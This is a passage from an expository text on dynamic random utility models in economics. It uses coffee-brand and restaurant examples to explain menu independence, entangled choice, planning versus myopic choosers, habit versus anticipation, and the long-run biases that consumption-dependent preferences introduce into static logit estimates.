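When the data cover every menu, at most one of the two pure explanations can account for an association between earlier and later choices. Menu independence means that people who could only get x and people who could only get y make the same later choices, on average. Choice set independence means that people who picked x from a larger menu later behave like people who could only get x. If both conditions held, the first choice would not help predict the second. Both fail in the three-brand example because people in that population have lasting preferences and are also affected by what they consume.

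Menu independence can hold even when consumption changes preferences, if the effects cancel out across shoppers. Suppose half the shoppers want the brand they had last and the other half want the other one. Whether the shop stocks only a or only b in week one, half the shoppers choose a in week two. An analyst would see no effect, although every shopper's preference in week two depends on what they drank in week one. A change in second-period shares is therefore stronger evidence for an effect of consumption than the lack of a change is against one.

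### What the comparison assumes

The shop's reason for stocking only *a* must be unrelated to its customers' tastes. A shop in a neighbourhood that likes *a* might well sell nothing else. Suppose there is no habit, as in world one, but 80% of this shop's customers lean towards *a*. When *b* arrives in week two, *a*'s share is 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.68, the same share that habit would have produced in a neighbourhood where 50% lean towards *a*. A chain of shops could avoid this problem by tossing a coin to decide which branches stock only *a*.

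The analyst also has to count everyone who faced the menu, including people who left without buying. In world three, suppose that when b is missing, people buy a only if it is their favourite. The next week, 68% of these buyers choose a, which looks like habit, but only 50% of all visitors do. If half the visitors also left without buying in world two, and going without coffee had no effect on them, a's share among all visitors the next week would be ½ × 0.68 + ½ × 0.5 = 0.59. The analyst would still detect the habit but would underestimate it.

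Mere exposure would also invalidate the inference, for instance if shoppers forgot about b during the week without it. Planning would too, because shoppers who know that b will be back next week might save their packet of a for later. With a larger menu, people might choose with next week's menu in mind. Then p(x, A) would have no single value, so the ratio in choice set independence would not be well defined.

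People can also link their choices on purpose, without any change in taste. Kashaev, Plávala and Aguiar (2024), in *Entangled vs. Separable Choice*, test a similar condition on sumo wrestlers, who gain a lot in rank from an eighth win in a tournament. They follow 344 pairs of wrestlers from a bout in which only one of the two was close to that threshold to their next meeting. A given wrestler won the next meeting 47% of the time if he had been near the threshold, and 56% if his opponent had been. The likely reason is that some wrestlers repay an earlier favour by losing. Menu independence would likewise fail if shoppers had agreements to keep.

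If no shop has ever stocked only a, an analyst might use a statistical model to predict what would happen, but the prediction depends on the model. Chambers and colleagues study a joint logit, in which each pair of choices has a fixed weight and its probability is that weight divided by the total weight of the available pairs. They prove that this model satisfies marginality in both directions only if the two choices are statistically independent, so it can't describe lasting tastes. In world one, "a twice" would have weight 0.34 and "a then b" 0.16. The joint logit would predict that 0.34/0.50 = 68% of shoppers choose a after a week when only a was stocked. The true figure is 50%, and the prediction is too high because the model assigns shoppers who had to drink a the same probabilities as shoppers who chose it.

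### Shares that fit each week but not both

Menu independence and complete monotonicity together still aren't enough to show that a purely preference-driven model fits. Suppose a shop sells four brands, and in both weeks everyone prefers a and b to c and d. Half the shoppers prefer a to b, and half prefer c to d. Their choices in the two weeks go together as follows:

| Menu in week one | Menu in week two | Choices |
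|---|---|---|
| {a, b} | {a, b} | half a then a, half b then b |
| {a, b} | {c, d} | half a then c, half b then d |
| {c, d} | {a, b} | half c then a, half d then b |
| {c, d} | {c, d} | half c then d, half d then c |

If one week's menu has only one of a and b, everyone takes it, and the other week's shares stay at one half. Static random utility fits each week's choices taken separately, and neither week's shares depend on the other week's menu. All the two-period Möbius sums are zero or more.

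Yet no distribution over pairs of preference orders produces this table. If consumption doesn't affect preferences, a shopper's week-two ranking is the same whatever the shop stocked in week one. A shopper who prefers a to b in week one must prefer a to b and c to d in week two, because people who choose a over b in week one go on to make those choices when offered each pair. People who choose d over c in week one go on to choose b over a, so this shopper must have preferred c to d in week one. But people who choose c over d in week one choose d over c in week two, which contradicts the shopper's week-two preference for c over d.

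Kashaev and colleagues call choices like these "entangled". Their paper is mostly about two people choosing at the same time, but the same argument applies to one population in two periods. Any fixed pair of rankings fits either one or three of the four combinations of menus, so the shares of people who fit each combination can add up to at most 3. In the table they add up to 4. Even if each row described only 80% of shoppers, with the rest doing the opposite, the total would be 3.2, which is still too high. At 75% or less, some distribution over pairs of rankings would fit.

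Physicists derived inequalities of this kind, called Bell inequalities, to test whether distant particles could have had fixed properties all along. Kashaev and colleagues study the case where each period has two possible menus of two options, with no option on both. They show that separate preferences fit the data if and only if marginality holds in both directions and the Bell inequalities hold.

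Chambers and colleagues prove that marginality in both directions holds exactly when some set of weights, possibly negative, on pairs of preference orders reproduces the data. The four-brand example has 16 possible pairs. The data result from a weight of 3/16 on each of the eight pairs that fit three combinations, and −1/16 on each of the eight that fit only one. These weights add up to one, but the negative ones can't be shares of shoppers.

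An effect of consumption can produce the table without negative weights. Suppose that people who drink a or b keep their ranking of those two, and then prefer c to d if they prefer a to b, and d to c otherwise. People who drink c or d reverse their ranking of those two, and then prefer a to b if they preferred c to d beforehand, and b to a otherwise. This is an odd but valid transition function, and it generates all four rows. The one-brand experiment can miss this effect. If the shop stocked only a in week one, half the shoppers would choose a over b in week two, just as if consumption had no effect. The analyst therefore has to look at how each shopper's choices in the two weeks are related, as well as at the shares in week two.

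### Is there a finite list of conditions?

Li studies purely preference-driven choice over any finite number of periods. If every period except the last has three options, a model of this kind fits the data if and only if all the multi-period Möbius sums are zero or more and changing the menu in one period never affects choices in the others. An earlier draft stated the result without the limit on the number of options, but the four-brand example shows that the limit is needed.

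The three-option case is special because choice frequencies identify the weight on every preference order. Chambers and colleagues prove that, for two periods, the conditions are sufficient if the choice frequencies in at least one period have only one random utility representation. Entanglement can therefore occur only if the frequencies in both periods have more than one representation. In the four-brand example, each week has the same ambiguity as Fishburn's populations.

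For larger menus, Li gives a condition called joint coherency, which resembles a rule about bets on what people will choose from various pairs of menus. If a list of bets never loses money overall, whatever pair of preference orders a person has, it must not lose money on average in the data. In the four-brand example, a bettor could receive 3 and pay 1 for each combination that a person fits. No pair of orders fits more than three combinations, so the bettor would never lose on any one person, but the frequencies in the table imply a loss of 1. Joint coherency characterises the model completely, but it covers infinitely many lists of bets.

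*Dynamic and Stochastic Rational Behavior* (Kashaev, Aguiar and colleagues, 2023) takes a different approach, using imaginary copies of a period. Suppose each shopper faced two copies of week two at once, one with a and b on the shelf and the other with c and d. In the four-brand example, shoppers who chose a in one copy would always choose c in the other if the week-one menu was a and b, but always d if it was c and d. The relationship between choices in the two copies would then depend on the week-one menu, which can't happen if only preferences matter. Each extra copy can make the test stricter, and the full set of tests characterises the model, but the paper gives no general limit on how many copies an analyst needs.

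In the later paper on entangled choice, Kashaev and colleagues prove that the test needs no more copies than there are menus in the second period, which makes it a finite system of linear equations and inequalities. However, their result is for a broader model, in which people can choose anything from each menu without following a preference order. Data that fail this test can't come from a purely preference-driven model, but data that pass might still be inconsistent with such a model, for example if people choose a over b, b over c and c over a.

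For any given number of options, the purely preference-driven model must have a finite list of inequalities, because there are only finitely many pairs of preference orders. No general formula for these inequalities is known that would be comparable to the Block–Marschak sums in the static model. Kashaev and colleagues say that deriving Bell-type inequalities for any number of menus and options remains an open question, even in their broader model. Without a formula, a computer can still check whether some set of nonnegative weights on pairs of orders reproduces the data, but the number of pairs grows quickly, from 24² = 576 with four brands to 720² = 518,400 with six.

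## Myopic and forward-looking choosers

In CDRUM, people choose whatever they like best today and ignore how it will affect their later preferences. Real people may look ahead. Someone who expects to get hooked on an expensive brand may avoid trying it, and someone who has booked a fish restaurant for tomorrow may order steak tonight.

Turansick compares CDRUM with a model of people who plan in this way. Each person has a ranking ▷ of whole pairs, where (x, y) means x today and y tomorrow, and picks the best pair that the two menus allow. With a distribution μ over these rankings, the data are

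p(x, y, A, B) = the total weight μ(▷) of all rankings that put (x, y) first among the pairs with x in A and y in B.

This model is static random utility with pairs as the options, and it assumes that people know tomorrow's menu when they choose today. Turansick calls it the dynamic random utility model. Kashaev and colleagues use the same name for a different model, in which people draw a utility function each period and maximise it over that period's menu. The name "random utility over pairs" avoids confusing the two.

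### A diner who wants both fish and steak

In Turansick's example of planning, a person wants to consume both x and y over the two periods, and has the ranking (x, y) ▷ (y, x) ▷ (x, x) ▷ (y, y). Let x be fish and y steak, over two nights:

| Menu on night one | Menu on night two | Choice |
|---|---|---|
| fish and steak | fish and steak | fish, then steak |
| fish and steak | fish | steak, then fish |
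| steak | fish and steak | steak, then fish |
| steak | fish | steak, then fish |

The night-one menu is the same in the first two rows, but the diner switches from fish to steak on night one when the night-two menu no longer includes steak. The share choosing fish on night one falls from 1 to 0, so marginality fails. Complete monotonicity also fails, because the two-period Möbius sum for steak and then fish, at the menus {y} and {x}, is 1 − 1 − 1 + 0 = −1.

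The earlier example of waning self-control also had a sum of −1, but this kind of planning can't explain it. Adding cake to the first menu raised the share choosing salad and then cake, and regularity rules out such an increase when the options are pairs.

### Planners who look myopic

Planning can't always be detected from total shares. Suppose half the shoppers like variety and rank pairs of coffee brands (a, b) ▷ (b, a) ▷ (a, a) ▷ (b, b). The other half prefer to stick to one brand and rank them (b, b) ▷ (a, a) ▷ (b, a) ▷ (a, b).

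| Menu in week one | Menu in week two | Variety lovers | Repeaters |
|---|---|---|---|
| {a, b} | {a, b} | a then b | b then b |
| {a, b} | {a} | b then a | a then a |
| {a, b} | {b} | a then b | b then b |
| {a} | {a, b} | a then b | a then a |
| {b} | {a, b} | b then a | b then b |

Every shopper's first choice changes when b drops out of week two, but the changes cancel out, so half the shoppers choose a in week one whatever the shop stocks later. Marginality therefore holds, and CDRUM fits the data exactly. The people in the fitted model do not plan ahead. Half of them start out preferring a and then always want the brand they did not just drink, while the other half start out preferring b and then always want the brand they just drank.

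Turansick states a general theorem: if data come from random utility over pairs and satisfy marginality, some CDRUM generates the same data. With two options the proof is short. Let X = {x, y}. Regularity already ensures that most of the Möbius sums are not negative, and the only kind left to check is

q(x, y, {x}, {y}) = 1 − p(x, y, X, {y}) − p(x, y, {x}, X) + p(x, y, X, X).

By marginality, p(x, y, X, {y}) is the share who choose x first from X, which is p(x, x, X, X) + p(x, y, X, X). Substituting this reduces the sum to p(x, x, {x}, X) − p(x, x, X, X). By regularity, this difference is also nonnegative.

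With three options, however, the theorem as stated in the 2025 paper is false. Consider four equally large groups of planners, all of whom put the pairs that start with c last:

| Group | Ranking of the other pairs, best first |
|---|---|
| 1 | ab, ba, aa, bc, ac, bb |
| 2 | ac, ba, aa, bb, ab, bc |
| 3 | bb, ac, aa, ba, bc, ab |
| 4 | bc, ab, aa, ba, bb, ac |

When the shop stocks a and b in week one, half the people choose a whichever of the seven possible menus follows in week two, but the menu affects which half. Groups 1 and 2 choose a first if all three brands will be available later, while groups 3 and 4 do so if only a will be.

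No CDRUM fits these groups. If the shop stocks a and b in both weeks, everyone who chooses a in week one switches to b in week two. If week two's stock is a and c instead, everyone who chose a switches to c. In a CDRUM, the half who initially prefer a to b must therefore rank a last after drinking it.

Suppose the shop stocks only a in week one. In week two, half of all shoppers then choose b over a, and half choose c over a. In CDRUM, all of these choices would come from the people who initially preferred a to b, so everyone else would have to rank a first. Half of all shoppers should then choose a when week two offers all three brands, but nobody does. The Möbius sum for choosing a twice, at the menus {a, c} and {a}, is −1/2.

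Turansick's proof in effect treats the people who choose x from A as the same people for every second menu B. Marginality keeps the size of this group constant across second menus, but its members can change.

The converse of the theorem, that planners can always reproduce data from CDRUM, holds for any number of options. Someone who ranks pairs by this week's option, and uses next week's option only to decide between pairs that start the same way, chooses exactly as a person in CDRUM would. This is hardly planning in the ordinary sense, since next week never affects this week's choice. But the variety lovers and repeaters do care about next week, and their data also fit CDRUM, so a good fit is not evidence that people are myopic.

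### Joint and conditional choice data

Turansick uses the theorem to argue for recording choices jointly. Studies of dynamic discrete choice commonly use conditional choice probabilities instead. These are p(x, A), the share choosing x from A in period one, and p(y, B | x, A), the share of them who then choose y from B. Using a single number p(x, A) already assumes marginality, because the share then cannot change with B.

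Pooling records with different second menus can hide planning altogether. Suppose the restaurant serves many diners who all want fish and then steak, and its second-night menu has both dishes half the time and only fish the other half. The diners choose fish on the first night if both dishes will be available on the second, and steak if only fish will be. The pooled records show a first-night share of 0.5 for fish, as if each diner chose at random. The analyst would then predict that half the diners start with steak when both nights offer both dishes, when in fact they all start with fish.

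If marginality holds, conditional probabilities lose no information, but they can't show that people are myopic and can't easily show that people plan. The four groups above violate complete monotonicity, so an analyst could use their conditional probabilities to reject CDRUM, but mere exposure could explain the same data.

An experiment that varies the second menu and announces it before the first choice would give more direct evidence. If p(x, A) changes with the announced menu, people are taking next week into account. Turansick notes that this inference does not depend on people maximising a preference, since even irrational choosers satisfy marginality if they ignore the later menu. As with the one-brand experiment, the experimenter must assign the menus at random.

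The announcement matters because people cannot plan around a menu they don't know about. A supermarket's records may satisfy marginality simply because its customers never know what it will stock. Since changes in individual first choices can cancel out, as they do for the variety lovers and repeaters, it helps to observe the same people under several announced menus. If people's tastes are otherwise steady, planners will switch their first choice when the second menu changes, even if the total number choosing each option stays the same.

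A false announcement would distinguish the two explanations even in data that show only how many people choose each brand. Suppose the shop stocks both brands in week one and says that it will have only a in week two. The variety lovers start with b and the repeaters with a. If the shop then stocks both brands in week two, everyone chooses a, because the variety lovers want to switch and the repeaters want the same brand again. In the CDRUM that fits the earlier table perfectly, announcements make no difference, and everyone chooses b in week two.

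Two models can therefore predict the same choice frequencies for every pair of menus and still make opposite predictions about a change in what people expect. They also differ on welfare. Planners choose the best available pair by their own ranking, so removing an option can't make them better off by that ranking. People in CDRUM don't rank pairs, so someone who drinks a today and regrets the habit tomorrow might have been better off without the option, depending on how much weight the analyst gives to each day's preferences. Choice frequencies that fit both models can't show whether a ban would help.

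### Choosing tomorrow's menu

People reveal more about their foresight when they can choose what will be available to them later, as in the lottery model by Frick and colleagues. In its forward-looking version, the value of consuming z today and facing menu A tomorrow is

u(z) + δ · E[value of the best choice from A],

where δ is a discount factor and the expectation covers how the person's tastes may change.

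Suppose a coffee subscription sends everyone the same coffee this week but lets them choose next week's menu, either {b} or {a, b}. A myopic subscriber has no reason to care which menu they get. A forward-looking subscriber prefers {a, b} if they might want coffee a next week, and is indifferent if they are sure they will want coffee b. Frick and colleagues' preference for flexibility axiom requires that people never strictly prefer the smaller menu.

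Another of their axioms, sophistication, relates these choices to what people do later. It requires that some subscribers with a given history later choose a from {a, b} if and only if some people with that history strictly preferred {a, b} to {b} in advance. If 30% of subscribers later choose a but none of them strictly preferred to have it on the menu, they did not foresee their own tastes.

Choosing the smaller menu is harder to interpret, because it could mean that a person expects to be tempted by brand a, or it could be noise. Many applied models of dynamic discrete choice add a random shock to each action, including the choice of a menu. In a logit version with equally appealing brands and no discounting, the larger menu has twice the weight of the smaller one, so a planner still chooses {b} a third of the time. Frick and colleagues show that people in these models decide early more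 than half the time, even when waiting carries no penalty and could give them better information.

In the forward-looking version, planners can be hard to detect when their choices don't affect tomorrow's menu. Today's consumption does not affect tomorrow's utility in this model, so a planner who faces a fixed menu tomorrow chooses today's favourite. Marginality then holds even though everyone looks ahead. Only choices that change the later menu reveal planning, and even those do not generally identify the discount factor δ.

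Someone can also foresee changes in taste without foreseeing the effects of their own consumption. Suppose two lotteries each determine which coffee a shopper drinks this week and the only brand available next week. The first gives brand a in both weeks or brand b in both weeks, and the second gives a then b or b then a, with equal chances in each case. Each brand is equally likely in each week under both lotteries, so Frick and colleagues' separability axiom requires people to treat them alike. A shopper who expects to form a habit would prefer the first lottery, while the diner who wants both fish and steak would prefer a lottery that gives one of each.

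### Habit or anticipation

Even when people clearly look ahead, their purchases may not show whether past consumption affects them. Crawford and Polisson (2013), in *Testing for Intertemporal Nonseparability*, compare two models of a consumer who plans purchases over many periods within a lifetime budget. In rational habit formation, utility in each period depends on current and past consumption. In rational anticipation, it depends on current and future consumption. When only neighbouring periods matter, consumers maximise one of these sums:

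habit: Σ βᵗ⁻¹ u(xₜ, xₜ₋₁)

anticipation: Σ βᵗ⁻¹ v(xₜ, xₜ₊₁)

Here xₜ is the bundle of goods consumed in period t, and β is the discount factor. Crawford and Polisson prove that any finite record of prices, interest rates and purchases that fits one model also fits the other. The data can still reject both models, since some patterns of purchases fit neither.

The proof changes the period in which the model counts each piece of utility. Suppose β is 0.9 and, under the habit model, having two cups of coffee this week and three next week gives a utility of 10 next week. An anticipation model can count the same pair of weeks as a utility of 9 this week. In general, it sets v(xₜ, xₜ₊₁) = β · u(xₜ₊₁, xₜ). The two sums are then equal for every consumption plan, provided both models treat consumption just before and after the recorded periods the same way.

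Both models assume stable preferences, perfect foresight and free borrowing and saving. The equivalence is therefore between two kinds of planner, whereas Turansick compares planners with myopic people. It also depends on assuming very little about the shapes of u and v. For example, if past smoking lowers utility in the habit model, then in the matching anticipation model smoking lowers utility at the time, and the pleasure comes from looking forward to the next cigarette. Assuming that people enjoy smoking while they do it would rule out this anticipation model. The equivalence also fails if habits build up in a lasting stock, as in Becker and Murphy's model.

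In *Intertemporal Consumption with Anticipating, Remembering, and Experiencing Selves*, Cosaert and Potoms (2024) avoid the problem by separating the utility of each purchase into the pleasures of looking forward to it, having it and remembering it. Their meaning of anticipation is narrower than Crawford and Polisson's, which lets future consumption affect current tastes in any way. People have longer to look forward to late purchases and to remember early ones. Heavy buying despite high prices therefore points to anticipation if it comes late in the year and to memory if it comes early.

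For a price change that consumers know about from the start, a habit model and its matching anticipation model predict the same purchases and lifetime welfare. They differ in when people receive the benefit. If a shop announces that it will stop selling a brand next month, its customers may lose some enjoyment right away under the anticipation model, but under the habit model this can happen only if they change what they buy now. Analysts who choose u and v separately may also get different predictions, because many utility functions fit the same finite record.

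Even the matching models could make different predictions after a surprise. Suppose shoppers unexpectedly have to drink brand a this week and can then revise their plans. Under habit, this week's coffee still affects next week's utility, so it can change what they buy. Under anticipation, next week's utility depends only on consumption from then on, so shoppers would make the same new plan whichever brand they had just drunk, unless the surprise changed how much money they have left.

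## When long-run choice frequencies depart from static random utility

A random joint choice rule links each person's choices in one period to their choices in the next. Analysts often have less detailed data, such as the total number of packets of each brand that one household bought in a year. They can interpret these totals by assuming that the household draws a preference order from the same distribution at each purchase, which is the individual interpretation of static random utility. But if consumption changes preferences, that distribution may depend on what the household's shop stocks, and the totals may then violate conditions that every static random utility model satisfies.

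### A long-run distribution for every menu

In *Random Utility, Repeated Choice, and Consumption Dependence*, Turansick follows one myopic person who faces the same menu A in every period. The person takes x_A(≻), the option in A that their current order ≻ ranks highest, and then draws the next order from the transition function t. The probability of moving from order ≻ to order ≻′ is therefore

m_A(≻, ≻′) = t≻′(x_A(≻), ≻).

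These probabilities define a Markov chain, a random process in which the next preference order depends only on the current one. The same t produces different chains at different menus, because someone who ranks c≻b≻a drinks c if the shop has it and b if it doesn't.

Turansick assumes that t is strict, meaning that every order has some chance of coming next, whatever the person has just chosen. Each chain then has a unique long-run distribution ν_A, which gives the share of periods that the person spends with each order. It satisfies

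ν_A(≻′) = Σ ν_A(≻) · m_A(≻, ≻′),

where the sum runs over all orders ≻. The long-run frequency p(x, A) is the total weight that ν_A puts on orders that rank x first in A. Static random utility has the same formula, but with one ν for all menus.

Without strictness, long-run choice frequencies may depend on the person's first choice. If today's choice always becomes tomorrow's favourite, someone who starts with brand a buys it forever. Turansick notes that an analyst who could freely choose the distribution of first choices could then explain any frequencies. A person with long memory can also get stuck with one option, as Moran, Fosset and colleagues (2020) show in *By Force of Habit*. In their model, each past choice of an option raises its utility by an amount that fades over time.

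Even with a strict t, choice probabilities can take a long time to approach their long-run values. Suppose that in the two-brand logit with a bonus γ for the last choice, brand a is 0.5 more appealing than b and γ is 5. The shopper's chance of buying a then takes about 46 weeks to get halfway to its long-run value. A year's purchases would mostly reflect which brand the shopper started with.

### Adding one brand doubles the share of another

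Suppose a shopper's preferences depend only on what they drank last:

| Last drink | Chance of a≻b≻c | Chance of c≻b≻a |
|---|---|---|
| a | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| b | 1/4 | 3/4 |
| c | 1 | 0 |

If the shop stocks only a and b, the shopper buys a when their order is a≻b≻c and b when it is c≻b≻a. The long-run share s of a satisfies

s = s × 1/2 + (1 − s) × 1/4, so s = 1/3.

If the shop stocks all three brands, the shopper buys a or c and never b. The share of a now satisfies

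s = s × 1/2 + (1 − s) × 1, so s = 2/3.

Adding c to the menu doubles the share of a. This violates regularity, and the Möbius sum for a at {a, b} is 1/3 − 2/3 = −1/3, so no static random utility model fits. Yet the shopper always buys the brand they like best at the time. Drinking b usually leaves them wanting c. If the shop has c, one cup ends the craving and they go back to a, but otherwise they settle for another b and the craving continues.

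The example is not strict, because four of the six orders have zero probability. It becomes strict if we scale the original probabilities to 94% of their values and then add 1 percentage point to each of the six orders. The share of a still rises, from about 35% to 64%, when c becomes available, so the violation does not depend on some orders having zero probability.

Turansick suggests that consumption dependence may explain many regularity failures in real choice data. It would not explain an attraction effect in which nobody takes the added option, because an option that nobody consumes does not change the Markov chain. In the example, by contrast, c accounts for a third of purchases. Turansick leaves open which frequencies the model with a strict t can produce.

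### When the static model errs, and by how much

In the September 2025 revision of *Intertemporal Aggregation of Choice Data with Consumption Dependent Preferences*, Turansick concludes that consumption dependence biases estimators based on the static model and causes the model's standard axioms to fail. The paper also characterises exactly when the static model errs and by how much.

To see what determines the size of the error, suppose a shop that has always stocked all three brands drops c. A third of the time, the shopper would have drunk c and now drinks b. In those cases, the chance that they rank a≻b≻c the next week is 1/4 instead of 1. Across all such shoppers, the weight on a≻b≻c falls by 1/3 × 3/4 = 1/4 in one week, from 2/3 to 5/12. The changed preferences then change consumption again, so the weight falls by another 1/16 the week after, then by 1/64, and so on. The falls add up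 to 1/3, the whole gap between the two long-run distributions.

The same calculation works for any two menus A and B. Let M_B be the table of transition probabilities at B, and let g = ν_A M_B − ν_A be the change in the distribution after one period at B. Then

ν_B − ν_A = g + gM_B + gM_B² + …

The gap is large if changing the menu has a big immediate effect on preferences, or if that effect fades slowly. The gap is zero exactly when g is zero.

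### Stable transition functions

Turansick calls a transition function stable if it produces the same long-run distribution at every menu with at least two options. The individual interpretation of static random utility is then valid, because a single ν describes the person at all of these menus.

If t depends only on preferences, it is always stable. The menu affects what the person consumes, but consumption doesn't affect the chain. This is true of the person who decides whether to take an umbrella based on the weather, no matter how long the rain usually lasts.

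If t depends only on the choice and there are at least three options, t is stable only if consumption has no effect on later preferences. Otherwise, the long-run distribution varies with the menu. Turansick proves this by contradiction. Suppose some order is less likely after x than after y, and that t is stable with long-run distribution ν. At the menu {x, y}, ν is a weighted average of t(x) and t(y), so the order's long-run probability lies strictly between its probabilities after x and after y. At {x, z}, ν is also an average of t(x) and t(z). Since the order is less likely after x than in the long run, it must be more likely after z. But at {y, z}, the order is more likely after y than in the long run, so it must be less likely after z, which is a contradiction.

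For transition functions that depend on both inputs, Turansick gives an averaging condition called local stability. Start with the long-run distribution ν at any one menu. Then take any menu B with three or more options and remove one of them, x. Only people who would have chosen x now do something different, and each of them takes their next choice y from B instead. The condition is

Σ ν(≻) · t(x, ≻) = Σ ν(≻) · t(y, ≻),

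where both sums run over the orders that rank x first in B, and y is the option that each order ranks second in B. Getting their second choice may change some people's later preferences, but the changes must cancel out across the group. Turansick proves that t is stable if and only if this holds for every such B and x. In the craving example, the condition fails when c leaves the full menu. The left side puts weight 1/3 on a≻b≻c, while the right side puts only 1/12 on it, and the difference is the one-week fall of 1/4.

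### Betting on tomorrow's preferences

Checking the averaging condition requires a long-run distribution. Turansick's other condition, no money pump, uses imaginary bets instead. Suppose the shopper lives two parallel lives, one near a shop that stocks only a and b and the other near a shop that stocks all three brands. An observer sees the shopper's preference order in each life and chooses an amount of money b(A, ≻) for each menu A and order ≻. The observer pays the amounts for today's orders and receives the amounts for tomorrow's.

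If the observer bets every day, the bets break even in the long run at each shop, because each order is tomorrow's order as often as it is today's. But the observer might profit by betting only on days when the shopper has the same order in both lives. Turansick proves that t is stable if and only if no such bet has a positive expected profit for every order the shopper might have today. In symbols, for every choice of nonnegative amounts there must be at least one order ≻ with

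Σ b(A, ≻′) · t≻′(x_A(≻), ≻) ≤ Σ b(A, ≻),

where the left side adds up over menus and tomorrow's orders, and the right side over menus.

In the craving example, an observer could choose $2 for c≻b≻a at the small shop, $1 for a≻b≻c at the large shop, and nothing otherwise:

| Order today | Pays | Expected receipt, small shop | Expected receipt, large shop | Expected profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| a≻b≻c | $1 | $2 × 1/2 = $1 | $1 × 1/2 = $0.50 | $0.50 |
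| c≻b≻a | $2 | $2 × 3/4 = $1.50 | $1 × 1 = $1 | $0.50 |

Under the other four orders, the observer would pay nothing and still make money on average. The bet makes a profit whatever the shopper's order is today, so t is not stable.

Turansick compares this result with theorems showing that traders with the same prior beliefs can't find a bet that all of them expect to win. Each menu corresponds to a trader, and its long-run distribution corresponds to that trader's prior.

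Both conditions are about t, which an analyst with only choice frequencies does not know. They are therefore more useful for checking whether a particular theory of habit or satiation is compatible with static random utility than for testing a household's shopping records.

### Habits that cancel out

Some transition functions are stable even though consumption changes preferences. Suppose at first that each of the six orders has a chance of 1/6 after any choice, so that consumption has no effect and ν is uniform. Now change what happens to two kinds of shopper who want c but can't get it, for some d between 0 and 1/6:

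| Order today | Drinks | Chance of a≻b≻c tomorrow | Chance of b≻a≻c tomorrow |
|---|---|---|---|
| c≻a≻b | a | 1/6 + d | 1/6 − d |
| c≻b≻a | b | 1/6 − d | 1/6 + d |

Shoppers who settle for a or b come to like that brand more. Both kinds of shopper buy c wherever it is available, so among menus with at least two brands, the changes matter only at {a, b}. Each order has weight 1/6, so the total change at {a, b} is d/6 − d/6 = 0. The long-run distribution therefore remains uniform at every menu, and the long-run frequencies equal those of static random utility.

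Linking each shopper's purchases over time still reveals the habit. If d is 0.1, a shopper who buys a from {a, b} buys it again next time with probability 0.53, compared with 0.5 without the habit. Stocking only a for a week would also reveal it, because no shoppers would be forming a habit for b to offset those forming one for a.

If the habit for a were slightly stronger than the one for b, or if c≻a≻b were slightly more common than c≻b≻a, the effects would no longer cancel. With three brands, a transition function has 90 probabilities that can vary freely, and stability imposes 15 independent equations on them. A transition function chosen without regard to those equations would almost certainly be unstable.

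However, an unstable transition function does not always produce frequencies that are inconsistent with static random utility. Suppose three brands, a, b and c, are equally appealing, and having drunk a brand last time doubles its weight in the logit formula. Because the brands are symmetric, each has a long-run share of 1/2 in any pair and 1/3 in the full menu. A static model with equal weight on all six rankings fits these frequencies exactly. But someone who can buy only a and b ranks c first a quarter of the time, because the brand they drank last always has double weight and is never c. When the shop starts to stock c, its share in the first week is therefore 1/4, not the 1/3 that the static model predicts.

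### Shops whose stock changes

An analyst can compare one person's choices at different menus only if the person's menu changes. Turansick therefore extends the model to menus that follow a Markov chain of their own. The money-pump theorem still holds after it is adjusted for the fact that today's preferences now come from a mixture of the menus the person may have faced yesterday.

If the shop draws its stock independently each week, then under any strict transition function the long-run distribution of shoppers' preferences is the same at every menu. Past menus affect the preferences a shopper brings to the shop, but today's menu carries no information about past ones. Static random utility therefore fits the long-run choice frequencies.

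That common distribution still depends on how often each menu appears. In the craving example, suppose the shop always stocks a and b and adds c in a random share w of weeks. The long-run share of a at both menus is then

(1 + 3w) / (3 + 3w).

The share of a is 39% if c is available in a tenth of weeks, 56% if c is available in half of them, and 65% if c is available in nine tenths. A static model fits the shop's records in each case, but it would mispredict the effect of a change in policy. If the shop had stocked c half the time and then dropped it for good, the model would predict that a would keep its 56% share, but that share would fall to 33%.

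Real shops tend to keep the same stock for a while. Suppose that c is available half the time overall, but the chance that it appears or disappears from one week to the next varies:

| Chance of a change each week | Share of a at {a, b} | Share of a at {a, b, c} |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (two separate shops) | 33% | 67% |
| 10% | 38% | 64% |
| 50% (independent draws) | 56% | 56% |
| 90% | 73% | 47% |

The shopper has the same transition function in every row. When the shelf's stock changes slowly, adding c appears to help a. When it changes almost every week, last week's shelf was probably the other one, so adding c appears to hurt a, as an ordinary competitor would. Static random utility fits the bottom row, but only by putting weight 0.27 on c≻a≻b, an order this shopper never has, so a good fit can misrepresent the person's preferences.

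Menus can also be related to preferences because people choose where to shop. Wang (2026), in *Random Utility Model with Endogenously Assigned Menus*, shows that rational people with fixed preferences can generate any apparent anomaly if the menus they face depend on those preferences. For example, suppose people who like a best go to a shop with all three brands, and everyone else likes b best and goes to a shop with only a and b. Then a has all the sales in the first shop and none in the second. Wang proposes estimating the share of the whole population that would choose an option if everyone faced a given menu, and derives bounds on that share from the frequencies of menus and choices. Data from several markets can determine the share exactly if preferences differ between markets but people get their menus by the same rule.

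An experimenter could solve Wang's problem by assigning people to shops at random, but this would not remove the effect of consumption. If the experimenter permanently assigned each shopper like the one in the craving example to one of the two shops, the long-run shares of a would still be 33% and 67%. Redrawing each person's menu every week would make the shares equal, but their level would depend on the experiment's mix of menus.

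### What a static logit infers from a habit

The lagged-choice logit shows how large the bias can be in an ordinary applied model. Suppose brand a is 0.5 more appealing than b, and the bonus γ for repeating the last choice is 1. The shopper buys a with probability 0.818 after drinking a and 0.378 after drinking b. The long-run share of a is

0.378 / (0.378 + 0.182) ≈ 0.674.

Without the habit it would be 0.622. An analyst who fits a static logit to the long-run share infers a taste gap of ln(0.674/0.326) ≈ 0.73, almost half as large again as the true gap. The shopper drinks a more often than b, so the bonus usually goes to a, and the static model counts it as part of a's appeal. For a true gap v, the inferred gap is

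ln[(1 + e^(γ+v)) / (1 + e^(γ−v))].

| Bonus γ | Long-run share of a | Inferred gap (true gap 0.5) |
|---|---|---|
| −1 | 0.568 | 0.27 |
| 0 | 0.622 | 0.50 |
| 1 | 0.674 | 0.73 |
| 2 | 0.706 | 0.88 |
| very large | 0.731 | 1.00 |

Habit can at most double the inferred gap, and satiation shrinks it towards zero. If the brands are equally appealing, the inferred gap is unbiased, however strong the habit is.

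The static logit reproduces the share of 0.674 by construction, so its error appears only when the analyst uses it to predict something else. If the shop permanently cuts the price of a, raising its appeal by another 0.5, the share is 0.757 in the first week and eventually reaches 0.807. The static model predicts an immediate share of 0.773, which is too high for a one-week discount and too low for the long-run share under a permanent one.

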